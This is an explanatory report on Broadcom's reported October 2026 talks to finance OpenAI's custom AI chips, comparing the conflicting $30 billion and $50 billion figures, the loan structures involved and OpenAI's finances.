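# Broadcom's talks to finance OpenAI's custom AI chips

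## The companies, the chips and the basic terms

The chipmaker Broadcom was in early talks in October 2026 to raise more than $50 billion for the custom AI chips it develops with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Now 財經's *博通尋求500億美元融資 為OpenAI訂購晶片提供支持*. The report said Broadcom had approached the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. 龙's *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化* reports that Bloomberg's sources put the debt at about $30 billion.

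A custom AI chip is a processor designed for one customer's AI work. Nvidia, the market leader, sells much the same graphics processors (GPUs) to all its customers. Broadcom works with each customer on a chip that suits that customer's models, and calls these chips XPUs. Google has bought chips this way for about ten years. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts in September 2026 that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU, according to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Tan has an interest in this comparison because Broadcom sells XPUs. Even at half the price of GPUs, a lab needs tens of billions of dollars to buy the chips before they earn anything.

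### What each company wants

OpenAI wants a great deal of computing power at a lower cost. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI (2025), the company's announcement of its deal with Broadcom. Bass and Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring*, reported that OpenAI meant to use its own chips mainly for inference, which is running a model after it has been trained, and that a chief reason for developing them was to cut costs. They also saw the deal as a hedge, since Broadcom's networking equipment competes with Nvidia's. OpenAI lacked cash, and at the time it did not expect to take in more than it spent until around the end of the decade.

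Broadcom wants to sell OpenAI the chips. Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal year, and Tan said that $16.7 billion of it came from AI semiconductors. Much of the growth he forecasts depends on the six customers that buy Broadcom's XPUs. Tan said four of them can pay for the chips themselves. The other two are OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Tan said that "it makes economic sense for Broadcom to invest and enable these guys". He estimated that each gigawatt of computing could bring an AI lab $30 billion a year in revenue. That estimate comes from the company selling the chips, and much of the case for lending depends on it being roughly right.

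But Broadcom would rather not lend the money itself. Amie Thuener, its chief financial officer, said on the same call that Broadcom relies on outside firms to judge the risk and provide the capital, "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves". Broadcom may guarantee part of the chips' value if a deal requires it.

Apollo and Blackstone, the outside firms, invest other people's money. Apollo managed about $1.03 trillion at the end of March 2026 and Blackstone over $1.3 trillion, according to their joint press release with Broadcom (Apollo, 2026). Both deal in private credit, lending by investment firms rather than by banks or through the public bond markets. When the two firms were negotiating a loan of roughly $35 billion with Broadcom in the spring, Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) said it would be one of the largest private credit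 deals ever.

These lenders want steady income from a borrower who has already signed. In a separate Apollo release (2026), Apollo partner Jamshid Ehsani called AI computing one of the most compelling new asset classes in finance and listed "contracted cash flows" first among its attractions. Apollo also owns Athene, which sells retirement savings products. That probably explains part of the appeal, because retirement money can stay in a loan for years as long as the payments keep arriving. Banks also take part in these deals. Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Citi and UBS arranged one portion of the $35 billion loan, so "private credit" describes the source of most of the money but not every firm involved.

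### The agreement of 13 October 2025

OpenAI and Broadcom announced their agreement on the custom chips a year before the financing reports. It covers 10 gigawatts of chips. OpenAI designs the chips and the systems around them, and the two companies develop and deploy them together. Broadcom also supplies the networking, which uses Ethernet, the common standard for linking computers. The companies aimed to install the first racks (cabinets full of chips and networking gear) in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029.

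A gigawatt is a unit of electric power, which the industry uses to state how much computing equipment a deal covers. One gigawatt of chips is as many chips as 1 gigawatt of electricity can run, which is about the output of a conventional nuclear power plant. *OpenAI & Broadcom Partner To Develop 10 Gigawatts Of Custom AI Accelerators* (Mukesh, 2025) compares the full 10 gigawatts to the needs of more than 8 million American households, or the output of five Hoover Dams. A deal's size in gigawatts doesn't determine its price or its computing speed, since a gigawatt of newer chips can do far more work than a gigawatt of old ones.

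Broadcom supplies only the racks. As Bass and Ghaffary noted, it delivers them to buildings that OpenAI or its cloud-computing partners run, and somebody else has to provide the land, the building and the power. This matters to the lenders too, because chips bring in no money while they sit in a warehouse.

The two companies had also made firmer commitments to some parts of the plan than to others. OpenAI said that they had "long-standing agreements" on developing and supplying the chips, and its lawyers, Morrison Foerster (2025), describe advising on such agreements. To deploy the racks, the companies had signed only a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal, usually before a full contract.

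The announcement includes no price or information about who would pay. When Bass and Ghaffary asked how OpenAI would finance the chips, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment. They put the going rate at roughly $35 billion per gigawatt for the chips alone, or $350 billion for all 10 gigawatts, but added that nobody outside the companies knew what Broadcom would charge. OpenAI did say that the deal had no investment or stock component, unlike its other chip deals that autumn. Nvidia had said it would invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI to support new infrastructure, and OpenAI's agreement with the chipmaker AMD also had an investment or stock component.

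### What Broadcom expects to deliver

Payment is due as the chips ship, and Broadcom has said when it expects that to happen. 龙 gave the figures as 5 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2028, compared with 5 for Anthropic in 2027 and 10 more in 2028. Tan's remarks on the September call support these figures, though he said "over 5 gigawatts" for OpenAI in 2028 and gave a smaller figure for 2027.

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
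|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 GW | 5 GW more | 10 GW more |
| OpenAI | first shipments | 1.3 GW | over 5 GW |

CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* and SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) give the same figures for OpenAI. The 1.3 gigawatts will all use Jalapeño, the partnership's first chip, which OpenAI unveiled in June 2026. The 2028 figure also includes Jalapeño's successor, whose design was still unfinished in September. On this schedule, OpenAI would have somewhat more than 6 of its 10 gigawatts by the end of 2028. It would need to install the rest in 2029 to keep to the original plan. OpenAI would be Broadcom's second-largest XPU customer in 2028, well behind Anthropic.

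Puresource News, summarising an earlier Broadcom call, described the 1.3 gigawatts as a contractual commitment. In September Tan used a less firm term, "planned deployment", and for 2028 he said only that Broadcom had "line of sight" to the larger figure. That phrase means that the company can see where the demand will come from, not that OpenAI has placed the order.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, added up the plans of Broadcom's customers and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Tan accepted the sum as a measure of demand, but he did not promise that all 30 gigawatts would go into service within those two fiscal years, because the data centres have to be ready first. He did have "a pretty high degree of confidence", CRN reported, that Broadcom would sell these customers $350 billion worth of AI chips over the two years.

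Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how Broadcom could be certain of the business, since the labs often depend on cloud companies for land, power and buildings, and those companies may prefer other chips. Tan conceded that the labs use other firms' data centres for now, but he expects them to run their own before long and said this was already happening. If he is wrong about the pace, deliveries could slip even if OpenAI still wants the chips.

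Rasgon divided Broadcom's forecast revenue by the gigawatts and got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, which Tan took as proof that XPUs are cheap. Yet Broadcom's first financing for Anthropic raised $35 billion for a little more than 1 gigawatt, about three times as much. Tan's caution may explain part of the gap, since the same revenue spread over fewer gigawatts gives a higher price for each. It can't explain all of it, because at $35 billion per gigawatt Broadcom's forecast would pay for only about 10 of the 30 gigawatts, and Tan expected the shortfall to be modest. Perhaps the Anthropic loan also covers equipment or costs that Broadcom doesn't record as revenue. The June press releases do not break the sum down, so the size of a reported loan for OpenAI can't yet be reliably converted into a quantity of chips.

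### The vocabulary of the loans

In June 2026, Broadcom set up a general financing programme, the AI XPV Platform, with Apollo and Blackstone as the first anchor investors. Apollo and its partners said the programme aims to make possible more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for leading AI labs, and the announcement names both Anthropic and OpenAI. The deliveries in the table above total a little over 22 gigawatts. The closeness of the two figures suggests that Broadcom expects outside lenders to pay for most of what it ships to the two labs.

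The $35 billion for Anthropic was the platform's first deal. Thuener said in September that later ones would have "unique features tailored to specific lab and investor needs", so OpenAI's terms may differ from Anthropic's. Nearly all accounts of these deals use the same few words.

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that exists to borrow money, own the chips and lease them out. For example, it might borrow $100 million to buy chips, lease them to an AI lab and use the rent to repay its lenders. The lab can then use the chips without buying them. Broadcom discussed a further borrowing of more than $60 billion after the June deal, and The Standard's *Broadcom in talks to raise more than US60 bln in debt* reported that a special-purpose vehicle would issue the debt.

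A tranche is one slice of a financing, with its own interest rate and its own place in the order of repayment. Bloomberg's reporting, as Quartz (2026) relayed it, split the $35 billion for Anthropic into three: a $6 billion slice called A1, a second of $24 billion, and a third that by subtraction came to $5 billion. Splitting the loan lets a cautious investor and a bolder one lend against the same chips. (Broadcom's executives also use the word more loosely. When Thuener spoke of "the first $35 billion tranche", she meant the whole Anthropic deal, as the first instalment of the platform.)

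Senior debt, also called first-lien debt, is what the vehicle repays first, out of the lease payments or the sale of the chips. Junior, or second-lien, lenders get whatever is left, so they charge a higher interest rate. Suppose a vehicle owes $80 million to senior lenders and $20 million to junior ones, the lab stops paying, and the chips sell for $90 million. The senior lenders recover everything and the junior lenders lose half their money. If the chips sell for only $60 million, the junior lenders get nothing, and the senior lenders lose $20 million unless somebody has promised to make up the difference.

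## What was reported in October 2026, and what has happened since

The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg each reported on the talks from their own sources but gave different sums. The Journal published first, on 7 October 2026. Wallstreetcn's news flash *报道：博通正设法为OpenAI所需的芯片安排超过500亿美元融资* attributes the figure of more than $50 billion to the Journal. It went out at 05:02 Beijing time on 8 October, which was still the afternoon of the 7th in New York. Before noon in Beijing, 龙 had written up Bloomberg's figure of about $30 billion. Because the two reports came only hours apart, the smaller sum probably doesn't reflect a cut that Broadcom made after the Journal's story.

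Bloomberg repeated the Journal's $50 billion figure, but its own sources gave the lower one, so the Journal's reporting is the only evidence for $50 billion.

### The Journal's report

The fullest English account of the Journal's story is a short article, *Broadcom (NASDAQ: AVGO), Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) And SpaceX Seek Tens Of Billions* (Scott, 2026). Broadcom had been working for some weeks to arrange the money and had approached lenders including Apollo and Blackstone. The talks were at an early stage, and the final size of the financing could change. According to Scott, a single anonymous source told the Journal that the financing could pay for "several gigawatts" of OpenAI's chips and might close before the end of the year.

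Some retellings made the closing date sound more certain. Scott wrote that the deal "may close" before the end of 2026, while Now 財經 reported that it was expected to close by then, without saying who expected it. Sina's *博通为OpenAI定制芯片研发寻求逾500亿美元融资* (2026), a copy of a flash from the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, gave the end of the year as the earliest likely date. It is safer to treat a deal in 2026 as something one source thought possible. The reported capacity also varies, with Now 財經 giving "up to" several gigawatts and Scott giving "several".

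Sina's flash almost certainly comes from the Journal too and isn't a third independent report, although it attributes the news to people familiar with the matter and doesn't mention the Journal. It appeared half an hour after Wallstreetcn's flash, and its sum, lenders and capacity match those in Scott's account of the Journal's story. Its headline is also misleading, because it says the money is for research and development. According to Al Bayan's *«برودكوم» تبحث تمويلاً يتجاوز 50 مليار دولار لرقائق «أوبن إيه آي»* (2026), the financing would support OpenAI's purchases of the chips, and Bloomberg's sources said the same.

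According to Sina, OpenAI calls its chip programme Nexus, and the first two generations are Jalapeño and Serrano. Serrano is presumably the successor that Broadcom was still designing in September. None of the accounts specifies which generation the loan would pay for. Under Broadcom's delivery plan, however, a loan for several gigawatts would have to cover not only the Jalapeño chips due in 2027 but also some of the 2028 deliveries, which include the second chip. Lenders might then be financing a chip that nobody has yet made in quantity.

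### Bloomberg's report

Bloomberg's sources described more tentative plans. According to 龙, they said Broadcom had held initial discussions about helping OpenAI buy the chips, but nobody had started a formal process and the plans could still change. The two companies might seek about $30 billion of debt. 龙 adds that it was unclear how quickly Broadcom could complete the financing, whereas the Journal's source had suggested a date.

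Broadcom, OpenAI and Blackstone declined to comment, according to 龙, who doesn't mention a response from Apollo. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since companies rarely discuss a loan while negotiating it. Broadcom's previous borrowing, which went ahead, drew similar responses when Bloomberg reported on it in August. According to The Standard, Blackstone declined to comment, and Broadcom and Apollo did not immediately reply to Reuters.

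### Why the sums differ

The only explanation with direct evidence is that the companies had not settled the size of the loan, which sources for both outlets said could change. Two well-informed people can give different totals at this stage, particularly if one works for a lender and the other for a borrower. But this doesn't explain a gap of as much as $20 billion.

Broadcom's previous borrowing shows how much such totals can change. On 20 August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Broadcom wanted up to $100 billion for Anthropic and unnamed "other companies". By early October, according to 龙, Broadcom was going ahead with $60 billion for Anthropic. If this was the same borrowing, the total had fallen by 40% in about six weeks, or Broadcom had postponed part of it. A drop from $50 billion to $30 billion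 would also be 40%.

The August reports suggest a second explanation, that the two outlets counted different parts of one deal. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, gave a total of more than $60 billion for the borrowing that SiliconANGLE put at up to $100 billion. These figures were compatible because, as Techzine's *Broadcom is working on an AI financing package* explains, the main portion was to be $60 billion to $70 billion, with about $30 billion of junior loans on top.

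Perhaps Bloomberg's $30 billion for OpenAI is likewise only the senior debt, and the Journal's figure also includes the junior debt. Nothing in the October accounts directly supports this, and the proportions don't fit very well. The junior debt would have to be at least $20 billion out of $50 billion, or 40%, compared with $18 billion of the $60 billion package for Anthropic, or 30%. But lenders might want a different split for OpenAI.

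The Journal's $50 billion could also include $30 billion of debt, with the rest coming from investors who would own part of the chips and wouldn't have to be repaid on a schedule. Scott calls the $50 billion "financing", which can cover both kinds of money, while Bloomberg's sources spoke of debt. However, Now 財經 and Wallstreetcn both describe the deals in the Journal's story as debt, and the closest precedent, the $60 billion for Anthropic, was all debt. Both facts count against this reading.

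Broadcom might also plan to raise the money for OpenAI's chips in stages, starting with $30 billion, but this is a guess from precedent. Techzine said that the August borrowing might come in several phases, and Broadcom's financing programme works in instalments.

The evidence that the OpenAI and Anthropic loans overlap is weaker still. SiliconANGLE speculated in August that the unnamed "other companies" might include OpenAI. If so, some of the money for OpenAI's chips could have been part of the earlier package, and OpenAI would have needed a smaller separate loan. But 龙 describes the package that went ahead as being for Anthropic.

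For now, the size of the financing is best given as a range, from about $30 billion to more than $50 billion. No source supports an average of $40 billion.

### How many chips the money would buy

The Journal's source linked a sum of money to a quantity of chips, so one can be checked against the other using the price in Broadcom's June deal for Anthropic. Campbell and Pau's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* describes that deal as a $35 billion order of chips for one gigawatt of computing. At that price, $50 billion would buy about 1.4 gigawatts and $30 billion a little under 0.9. The actual capacity in the June deal was slightly more than one gigawatt, which would raise both results a little.

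Neither result is "several gigawatts". Three gigawatts at the June price would cost $105 billion, about twice the sum that the Journal reported.

Two other figures give a much lower price per gigawatt. Gardizy's *OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* reported on an earlier attempt to finance the first phase of OpenAI's chips, which was 1.3 gigawatts. At $18 billion, that works out at about $14 billion per gigawatt, close to the $11 billion to $12 billion Rasgon derived from Broadcom's revenue forecast.

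| Basis for the price | Price per gigawatt | $30 billion buys | $50 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| June deal for Anthropic | $35 billion | 0.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| First phase for OpenAI | about $14 billion | 2.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Rasgon's estimate | $11–12 billion | 2.5–2.7 GW | 4.2–4.5 GW |

At either of the lower prices, the Journal's figure of more than $50 billion would pay for around four gigawatts, which is consistent with the several gigawatts it reported. Bloomberg's figure would pay for between two and three.

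It isn't clear which price to use. The June figure is money that lenders actually provided for roughly that much computing, but it is for another customer's chips and may include costs besides the chips. The $18 billion is specific to OpenAI but may not have been the full cost of the first phase. Rasgon's estimate is an average across Broadcom's customers and depends on a forecast by Broadcom, which hopes to make the sales.

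The price could also be close to $35 billion a gigawatt if the loan covers only part of the bill. Three gigawatts at the June price would cost $105 billion, so a $50 billion loan would leave $55 billion to come from elsewhere. No account mentions other funding, and OpenAI is short of cash, so a lower price seems more likely. The Journal's source may also have been speaking loosely, or may have meant "up to" several gigawatts, as Now 財經 reported.

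Broadcom plans to deliver 1.3 gigawatts of chips to OpenAI in 2027 and more than 5 gigawatts in 2028. At the June price, a $50 billion loan would just cover the 2027 chips, and a $30 billion loan would cover about two-thirds of them. At $14 billion per gigawatt, either loan would cover all of the 2027 chips. The $30 billion loan would also cover 0.9 gigawatts of the 2028 chips, and the $50 billion loan would cover 2.3 gigawatts.

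Even $50 billion would not pay for the 6 gigawatts or more that OpenAI is due to receive by the end of 2028, let alone the full 10 gigawatts, at any price in the table. If this loan goes ahead, OpenAI will probably need other loans, or enough revenue to pay for the remaining chips.

### What the reports leave out

None of the accounts names the borrower or gives an interest rate, a lease length or a split between senior and junior debt. They also don't mention whether Broadcom would guarantee any of the money. Al Bayan reported that the value, structure and completion date were all unsettled, so some of these terms may not have been set yet.

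Scott's article describes a structure in which investors fund a separate company that buys chips and leases them out, but that passage is about Oracle, which was negotiating its own loan at the time. Broadcom used a special-purpose vehicle for Anthropic and may well do the same for OpenAI, but this is an inference from the earlier deals, as is any suggestion that Broadcom would again back part of the debt.

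The most important missing detail is who would borrow the $50 billion, because that could greatly change the risks to OpenAI, Broadcom and the lenders. If OpenAI borrowed the money directly, it would owe the lenders the full amount whatever happened to the chips. If a special-purpose vehicle borrowed it, OpenAI would owe rent under a lease, and the lenders' protection would depend on the terms of that lease, the resale value of the chips and any guarantee.

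### Where the talks stood

As of 8 October 2026, Broadcom was in early talks and there was no deal. No lender had publicly committed money to OpenAI's chips, and Bloomberg's sources said the formal process had not begun. The companies may have since signed a deal, changed its size or dropped it.

Broadcom's last borrowing, the $60 billion financing for Anthropic, started about six weeks after the first reports of talks in August. At roughly that pace, a financing for OpenAI would have started in the second half of November, which fits the Journal's suggestion of a deal by the end of the year. But the Anthropic talks may have been further along when the news came out, and many of the same lenders were still busy with that deal in October. Reportedly, banks had only just begun inviting others to join its $42 billion of senior debt, and Blackstone had committed $9 billion to the junior debt.

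Forecasts of closing dates can be unreliable. Bloomberg's sources expected SpaceX to complete its own $40 billion chip financing in 2027, but Elon Musk says the deal has already closed, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*.

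## Why OpenAI needs outside money, and the earlier plan that stalled

OpenAI and Broadcom had tried to finance these chips before the October talks. The Information, a technology news site, reported in May 2026 that the companies had announced their partnership in October 2025 without working out how OpenAI would pay. By May, they had a plan for Broadcom to put up the money itself, but it depended on Microsoft, which had not agreed to take part.

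### The $18 billion plan

The plan covered the project's first phase, 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño chips costing about $18 billion. According to *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips Hits Snag* (Nayar, 2026), Broadcom would finance this phase only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of the chips. Microsoft would install them in its own data centres and rent them to OpenAI. The Information learned this from people familiar with the talks and from a memo an OpenAI executive sent to colleagues in April.

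A firm purchase from Microsoft would have guaranteed Broadcom 40 per cent of the $18 billion, or $7.2 billion, whatever happened to OpenAI, leaving $10.8 billion dependent on OpenAI. Without Microsoft, Broadcom would have depended on one loss-making customer for the full amount. Newsquawk's *OpenAI's AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag* quotes the original report, in which a person involved in the talks said the commitment would make Broadcom confident of getting its money back, because Microsoft is very creditworthy and has run data centres for decades.

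Microsoft would have taken on part of the risk, because if OpenAI had stopped renting, Microsoft would still have owned $7.2 billion of processors designed for OpenAI's needs.

The two companies also disagreed about the design of the data centres. OpenAI wanted them optimised for its own chip, while Microsoft preferred its standard design, which suits many kinds of equipment. Nayar doesn't give Microsoft's reasons, but one is probably that a standard building can take another customer's machines if OpenAI leaves, while a specialised one might need expensive changes first.

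Microsoft may have held back partly because it could learn from the chips without buying any. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said of OpenAI's work on chips and systems that "we get access to all of it" (Nusca, 2025, *Microsoft will use OpenAI custom chip effort to inform its own*). This access was valuable to Microsoft, whose own custom chips had been delayed or had fallen short of Nvidia's performance, according to media reports that the Irish broadcaster RTÉ cited in October 2025.

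The memo also showed that OpenAI and Broadcom disagreed about who should deal with the risk that Microsoft might not buy. Broadcom was unhappy about the risk and thought OpenAI should make sure Microsoft bought. Sachin Katti, the OpenAI manager who wrote about the arrangement, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" and a long-term drag, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. He wanted to go ahead anyway for strategic reasons, and noted that the arrangement would apply only to the first chip. He probably objected to the cost. Microsoft would have wanted a profit on the rent, so OpenAI would have paid a middleman to use a chip it had designed to save money.

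The Decoder's headline overstates the threat to the project. The article says that Broadcom wouldn't *finance* the chips without Microsoft, and the memo said only that a refusal would change the financing terms. All these accounts are based on one report, and the press learned Broadcom's position largely from an OpenAI executive's description of it.

### What became of the plan

Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a purchase since then, and there is no clear sign that the companies settled the dispute. The best evidence of progress is OpenAI's announcement of Jalapeño on 24 June 2026, in which Hock Tan of Broadcom said the partnership would enable large data centres "with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". If Microsoft is to house some of the chips, the two sides have presumably moved closer to agreement about the buildings. But Microsoft could house chips that somebody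 else owns, and the announcement doesn't mention a sale.

The project went ahead in the meantime. OpenAI had samples of the chip running in a laboratory by June, and in September Tan still planned to deliver 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, the same amount as the first phase. He told analysts that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips to its customers, but he remained cautious about the buildings and wasn't sure the customers would install the chips on time, CRN reported.

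In the spring, Broadcom was prepared to finance the chips itself if Microsoft's credit backed part of the deal. By June it had turned to outside investors, through the AI XPV Platform. 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026) mentions the platform as background to the October talks but doesn't report that the loan for OpenAI would be part of it. That seems likely, though, because Broadcom approached the same two investment firms.

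Outside lenders want reassurance, as Broadcom did. In the June deal for Anthropic, they got it from Broadcom, which provided "a key financial backstop", according to Campbell and Pau. Judging by that deal, if Broadcom does the same for OpenAI, it will take on much of the risk it wanted Microsoft to share in the spring. Microsoft might still buy some of the chips, which would reduce the amount the lenders have to provide, but the October accounts don't mention this.

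### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so the figures below come from leaks and from forecasts it gave investors. They are the most recent available in early December 2026. Cash burn is the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in.

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $13 billion | $35 billion | about $105 billion |
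| Cash burn | $8 billion | $45 billion | $40 billion |

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast earlier, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, relays that the February forecast was $25 billion and that OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter. To reach $45 billion, it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. 杨 gives the main causes as large purchases of computing power and the development of hardware, including Jalapeño and a consumer device.

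OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by about 50% between the second and third quarters, to around $10 billion, and then stalled. The company ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. But annualised revenue had already been flat for some weeks before the release, so the model can't be the whole explanation.

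Annualised revenue is the sales of a short period projected over a year. In *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) explains that OpenAI combines its income from current subscriptions with an estimate of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

The stall matters much more for 2027 than for 2026. Annualised revenue of $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter, close to the nearly $13 billion OpenAI forecast for the last quarter of 2026. But to take in $105 billion in 2027, it would need to average more than twice its present rate. If the rate rose in a straight line from $50 billion in January, it would have to reach $160 billion by December.

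OpenAI's revenue figures have also confused its investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told them annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) instead says that $70 billion or more was OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2026, which it no longer looks likely to meet. The internal target supports this second account. If $50 billion is 20% below that target, OpenAI was aiming for about $62 billion at the end of November, which would put it on course for roughly $70 billion about a month later. Missing a forecast is less serious than misstating current sales, but either would concern a lender.

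OpenAI responded to the reports by saying that its business is becoming more diverse. A spokesperson told Forlini that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". Advertising still brings in only about $3 billion a year, or 6% of total revenue. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December, according to 虎嗅网.

### What OpenAI has agreed to spend

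OpenAI held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 杨, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Much of this presumably came from a March 2026 share sale, for which investors committed $122 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). So OpenAI could pay the $18 billion for the first phase today with less than a fifth of its cash.

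OpenAI is short of cash only in relation to its plans. It told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A July presentation put spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that the second figure may cover more kinds of spending than the first. 杨 puts the cost of OpenAI's computing agreements to 2030 at about $750 billion. Even the lowest of these three figures is more than four times the higher estimate of OpenAI's cash.

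The same presentation forecast a total cash burn of $278 billion over those five years, down from the $305 billion forecast in May. Spending on computing can rise while cash burn falls because, as Stan explains, OpenAI's partners pay for much of the construction and equipment, and OpenAI pays them back over time. The forecast seems to assume outside money will be available. If OpenAI had to buy all its chips outright, it would burn cash much faster.

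Custom chips alone could use up the money OpenAI has now. Broadcom plans to deliver more than 5 gigawatts of chips to OpenAI in 2028. Five gigawatts would cost about $70 billion at the first phase's price per gigawatt, or $175 billion at the price in the June deal for Anthropic. The Decoder puts the cost of the chips for all 10 gigawatts at up to $180 billion.

### Four ways to pay

OpenAI could pay for the chips in four main ways. They differ in who owns the chips and who loses money if customers want less AI than OpenAI expects.

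| Way to pay | Who owns the chips | Who loses if demand falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from new shares | OpenAI | OpenAI's shareholders |
| Borrowing in OpenAI's own name | OpenAI | OpenAI's shareholders, then its lenders if it can't repay them |
| Renting from a cloud company | The cloud company | OpenAI until the contract ends or it stops paying, then the cloud company |
| Leasing from a special-purpose vehicle | The vehicle | OpenAI while it can pay the rent, then the vehicle's lenders and anyone who guaranteed the debt |

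Selling shares is the safest way for OpenAI to raise money, because it never has to repay the investors. On paper, it would also dilute the existing owners only slightly. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, OpenAI could raise $50 billion by selling less than 4% of the company.

OpenAI has had difficulty finding buyers for its shares. In September it hoped to sell $30 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, and that was still its goal when the chip talks became public in early October. By the end of the month it had cut the goal to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser said that no wealthy clients were interested.

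A stock market listing could raise far more. Anthropic raised over $100 billion from its listing in November, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027, which would be in time to pay for the 2028 chips. But two investors warned that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

If OpenAI borrowed in its own name, it could keep the chips and avoid selling shares cheaply. But it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, as Dina notes. Many large bond investors rely on ratings to decide what they may buy. OpenAI still plans to use the debt markets to pay for some of its growth.

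The Decoder reported in the spring that lenders had cut a planned loan to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, from $10 billion to $6 billion. SoftBank had offered its OpenAI shares as security, and lenders hesitated because they couldn't reliably value shares in a private company. This shows that lenders were wary of OpenAI shares as collateral, but it isn't a judgement on whether OpenAI would pay rent for chips it needs. The Decoder mentions the loan only briefly, so its account is thin evidence for anything more.

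If OpenAI rents its chips from a cloud company, it doesn't have to buy them, and the cloud company also supplies the building and the power. The cloud company takes the risk that OpenAI will leave or stop paying. That risk is fairly easy to accept with Nvidia's processors, which many other customers want, but harder with a chip that OpenAI designed for itself. Microsoft's hesitation in the spring is consistent with this. OpenAI would also pay the cloud company's profit margin, which is probably what Katti disliked.

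**Leasing from a special-purpose vehicle** resembles renting, but the vehicle has no other business to absorb a loss, which is why Broadcom's backstop was so important in the Anthropic deal. OpenAI would not have to buy the chips or sell shares at a disappointing valuation, but it would owe rent for years on chips it might not need.

Under the spring plan, OpenAI would have rented about 40% of the chips from Microsoft, and Broadcom would have financed the rest with a loan. In October, Broadcom was looking for lenders who could replace its own money, and possibly Microsoft's.

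### Can OpenAI carry the payments?

The argument that OpenAI could pay the rent on leased chips starts with its revenue. A lease that spread $50 billion over five years would cost $10 billion a year before interest, which is a fifth of OpenAI's current annualised revenue and less than a tenth of what it expects to take in next year. Some of that rent would replace money OpenAI would otherwise spend on Nvidia's chips.

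OpenAI would also have a strong reason to keep paying. It intends to run ChatGPT and its other products on Jalapeño, so if it lost the chips, it would lose some of the revenue from those products. A company in difficulty would probably delay new projects, such as a consumer device, before it gave up the machines that serve its paying customers. OpenAI's sales are also expected to grow from about $13 billion in 2025 to $35 billion in 2026, about 16% more than it had previously forecast for 2026.

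These figures are hard to reconcile with Tan's estimate that a gigawatt of computing can bring a lab $30 billion a year, which would make the case look overwhelming. At that rate, the first 1.3 gigawatts would bring in $39 billion a year, more than OpenAI expects to earn in 2026 from everything it runs, so a lender would be wise to assume much less.

The case against OpenAI is that its cash may run low just as the largest deliveries arrive. If it had $100 billion at the end of September and burns about $14 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and the $40 billion it forecasts for 2027, it would have about $46 billion left at the end of 2027, or up to $66 billion if it completes its $20 billion share sale. If the July forecast of $278 billion in cash burn by 2030 still holds, OpenAI would burn another $193 billion from 2028 to 2030. At that rate, about $64 billion a year, its remaining cash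 would last roughly a year. Starting with Forlini's figure of $130 billion instead of $100 billion would add about six months, and a successful listing could add much more.

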